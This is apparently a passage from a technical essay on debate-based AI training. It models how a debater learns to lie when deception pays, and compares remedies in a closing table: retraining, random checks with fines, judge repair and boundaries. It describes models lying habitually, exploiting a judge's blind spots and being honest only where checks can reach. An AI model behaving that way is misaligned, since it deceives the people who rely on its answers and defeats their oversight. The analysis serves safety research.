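| 10 | 0.07% | 1.2% |
| 20 | 0.005% | 13% |
| 30 | 0.0002% | 65% |

The test result improves at every step while the model comes to lie habitually. Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help. A useful test needs information that the judge lacks, such as verified answers or the work of experts with much more time. It also needs questions that the model can't distinguish from its training questions. Otherwise the model could learn to be honest only where someone can check.

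Instead of rejecting a dishonest candidate, a developer could retrain it toward honesty before making it the new reference. If retraining multiplies the odds of lying by exp(−k), then one full round multiplies them by

exp( d/η ) · exp( −k ) = exp( (d − ηk)/η ).

Retraining thus has the same effect on the next reference as subtracting ηk from the payoff for lying. With d = 0.05 and η = 0.2, it has to reduce the odds of lying by more than 22% in each round to keep them from rising. If a lie earned 0.2, the required reduction would be 63%. Retraining only on recognized lies would leave the last column of the table almost unchanged.

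### Changing the payoffs so that honesty wins

The retraining formula suggests a more direct approach, penalizing lies in the game itself. If checks find a lie with probability v and the liar then loses f points, the average value of lying falls from d to d − vf. Giving those points to the opponent keeps the game zero-sum. Checking one debate in ten, with a penalty of 1 for each lie found, would turn an advantage of 0.05 into a loss of 0.05. Repeatedly replacing the reference policy would then reduce lying from 1% to 0.08% in ten rounds, and further toward zero after that.

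Checking one debate in a hundred with a fine of 10 gives the same average but makes the rewards much noisier. Either way, the model must not be able to predict which debates get checked. The fine also has to outweigh the gain from every kind of lie. If the checks always miss a profitable lie, it keeps its full value, and replacing the reference policy will keep making it more common.

Debate protocols are attempts to set the payoffs so that lying loses, and the theorems about them show what this requires of the judge. When the judge has faults, the developer has to find and repair them. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, describe a procedure for a single agent with a faulty reward. They learn a correction to add to a reward function written by a person. In each round, they train a policy on the corrected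 reward, have people compare its behavior with that of a reference policy, and use the comparisons to update the correction.

The learning objective keeps the correction near zero where the original reward already agrees with the human preference. Where they disagree, it favors lowering the reward of the rejected behavior over raising that of the preferred one, on the assumption that reward hacking usually comes from rewarding bad behavior too highly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues report that the procedure matched or outperformed all the alternatives they tried on a set of reward-hacking benchmarks and needed far fewer human comparisons. The tasks were not debates, and no opponent was learning at the same time.

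In this procedure the reference is a point of comparison and doesn't restrain the policy. It need not perform well, as long as people can see what it does better than the policy that exploits the reward. An honest reference could serve the same purpose in debate. People would compare its answers with the trained debater's and adjust the judge's scores where the debater wins by deception.

Replacement could help find the judge's faults, because it makes profitable lies common enough for a reviewer to notice. A developer could train a disposable copy with replacement, have people compare it with the honest reference, repair the judge and discard the copy. Starting the next run from the first reference matters because a copy that had gone through twenty replacements at d = 0.05 would need another twenty at d = −0.05 to bring lying back to 1%.

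The repair, like a test, depends on people who can recognize what the judge missed. It must also be thorough, because over 160 replacements even an advantage of 0.001 is more than the earlier bound allows. A boundary around the honest reference could limit the damage from any faults the repair misses, but it would slow learning.

### The designs compared

The last column gives the final rate of lying in the running example, first when lying raises the payoff by 0.05 and then when it lowers it by 0.05. The boundary is c = 0.041, the test is accurate and rejects candidates that lie more than 2% of the time, and the average fine is 0.1. The second row assumes the same η for both players.

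| Design | Where play converges | What protects honesty | Where it fails | Lying when it pays / costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference with a second, moving pull | Regularized equilibrium | A constant penalty | Keeps the reference's errors; large rewards overcome the penalty | 1.28% / 0.78% |
| Reference kept for its meaning | Regularized equilibrium | The reference's own content | The reference lacks the right information | 1.28% / 0.78% |
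| Shrinking penalty | Exact equilibrium nearest the first reference | Choice among tied equilibria | Lying pays; learning is slow or noisy at small η | 100% / 0% |
| Replacement inside a boundary | Equilibrium of the restricted game | A limit on distance | Blocks discoveries as well as lies | 5% / 0% |
| Replacement after a test | Exact equilibrium if every candidate passes | Rejection of dishonest candidates | The test has the judge's blind spots | 1.64% / 0% |
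| Changed payoffs with replacement | Exact equilibrium of the new game | Lies lose | Some profitable lies escape the checks | 0% / 0% |
| Replacement alone | Exact equilibrium | Only the payoffs | Lying pays, even slightly | 100% / 0% |
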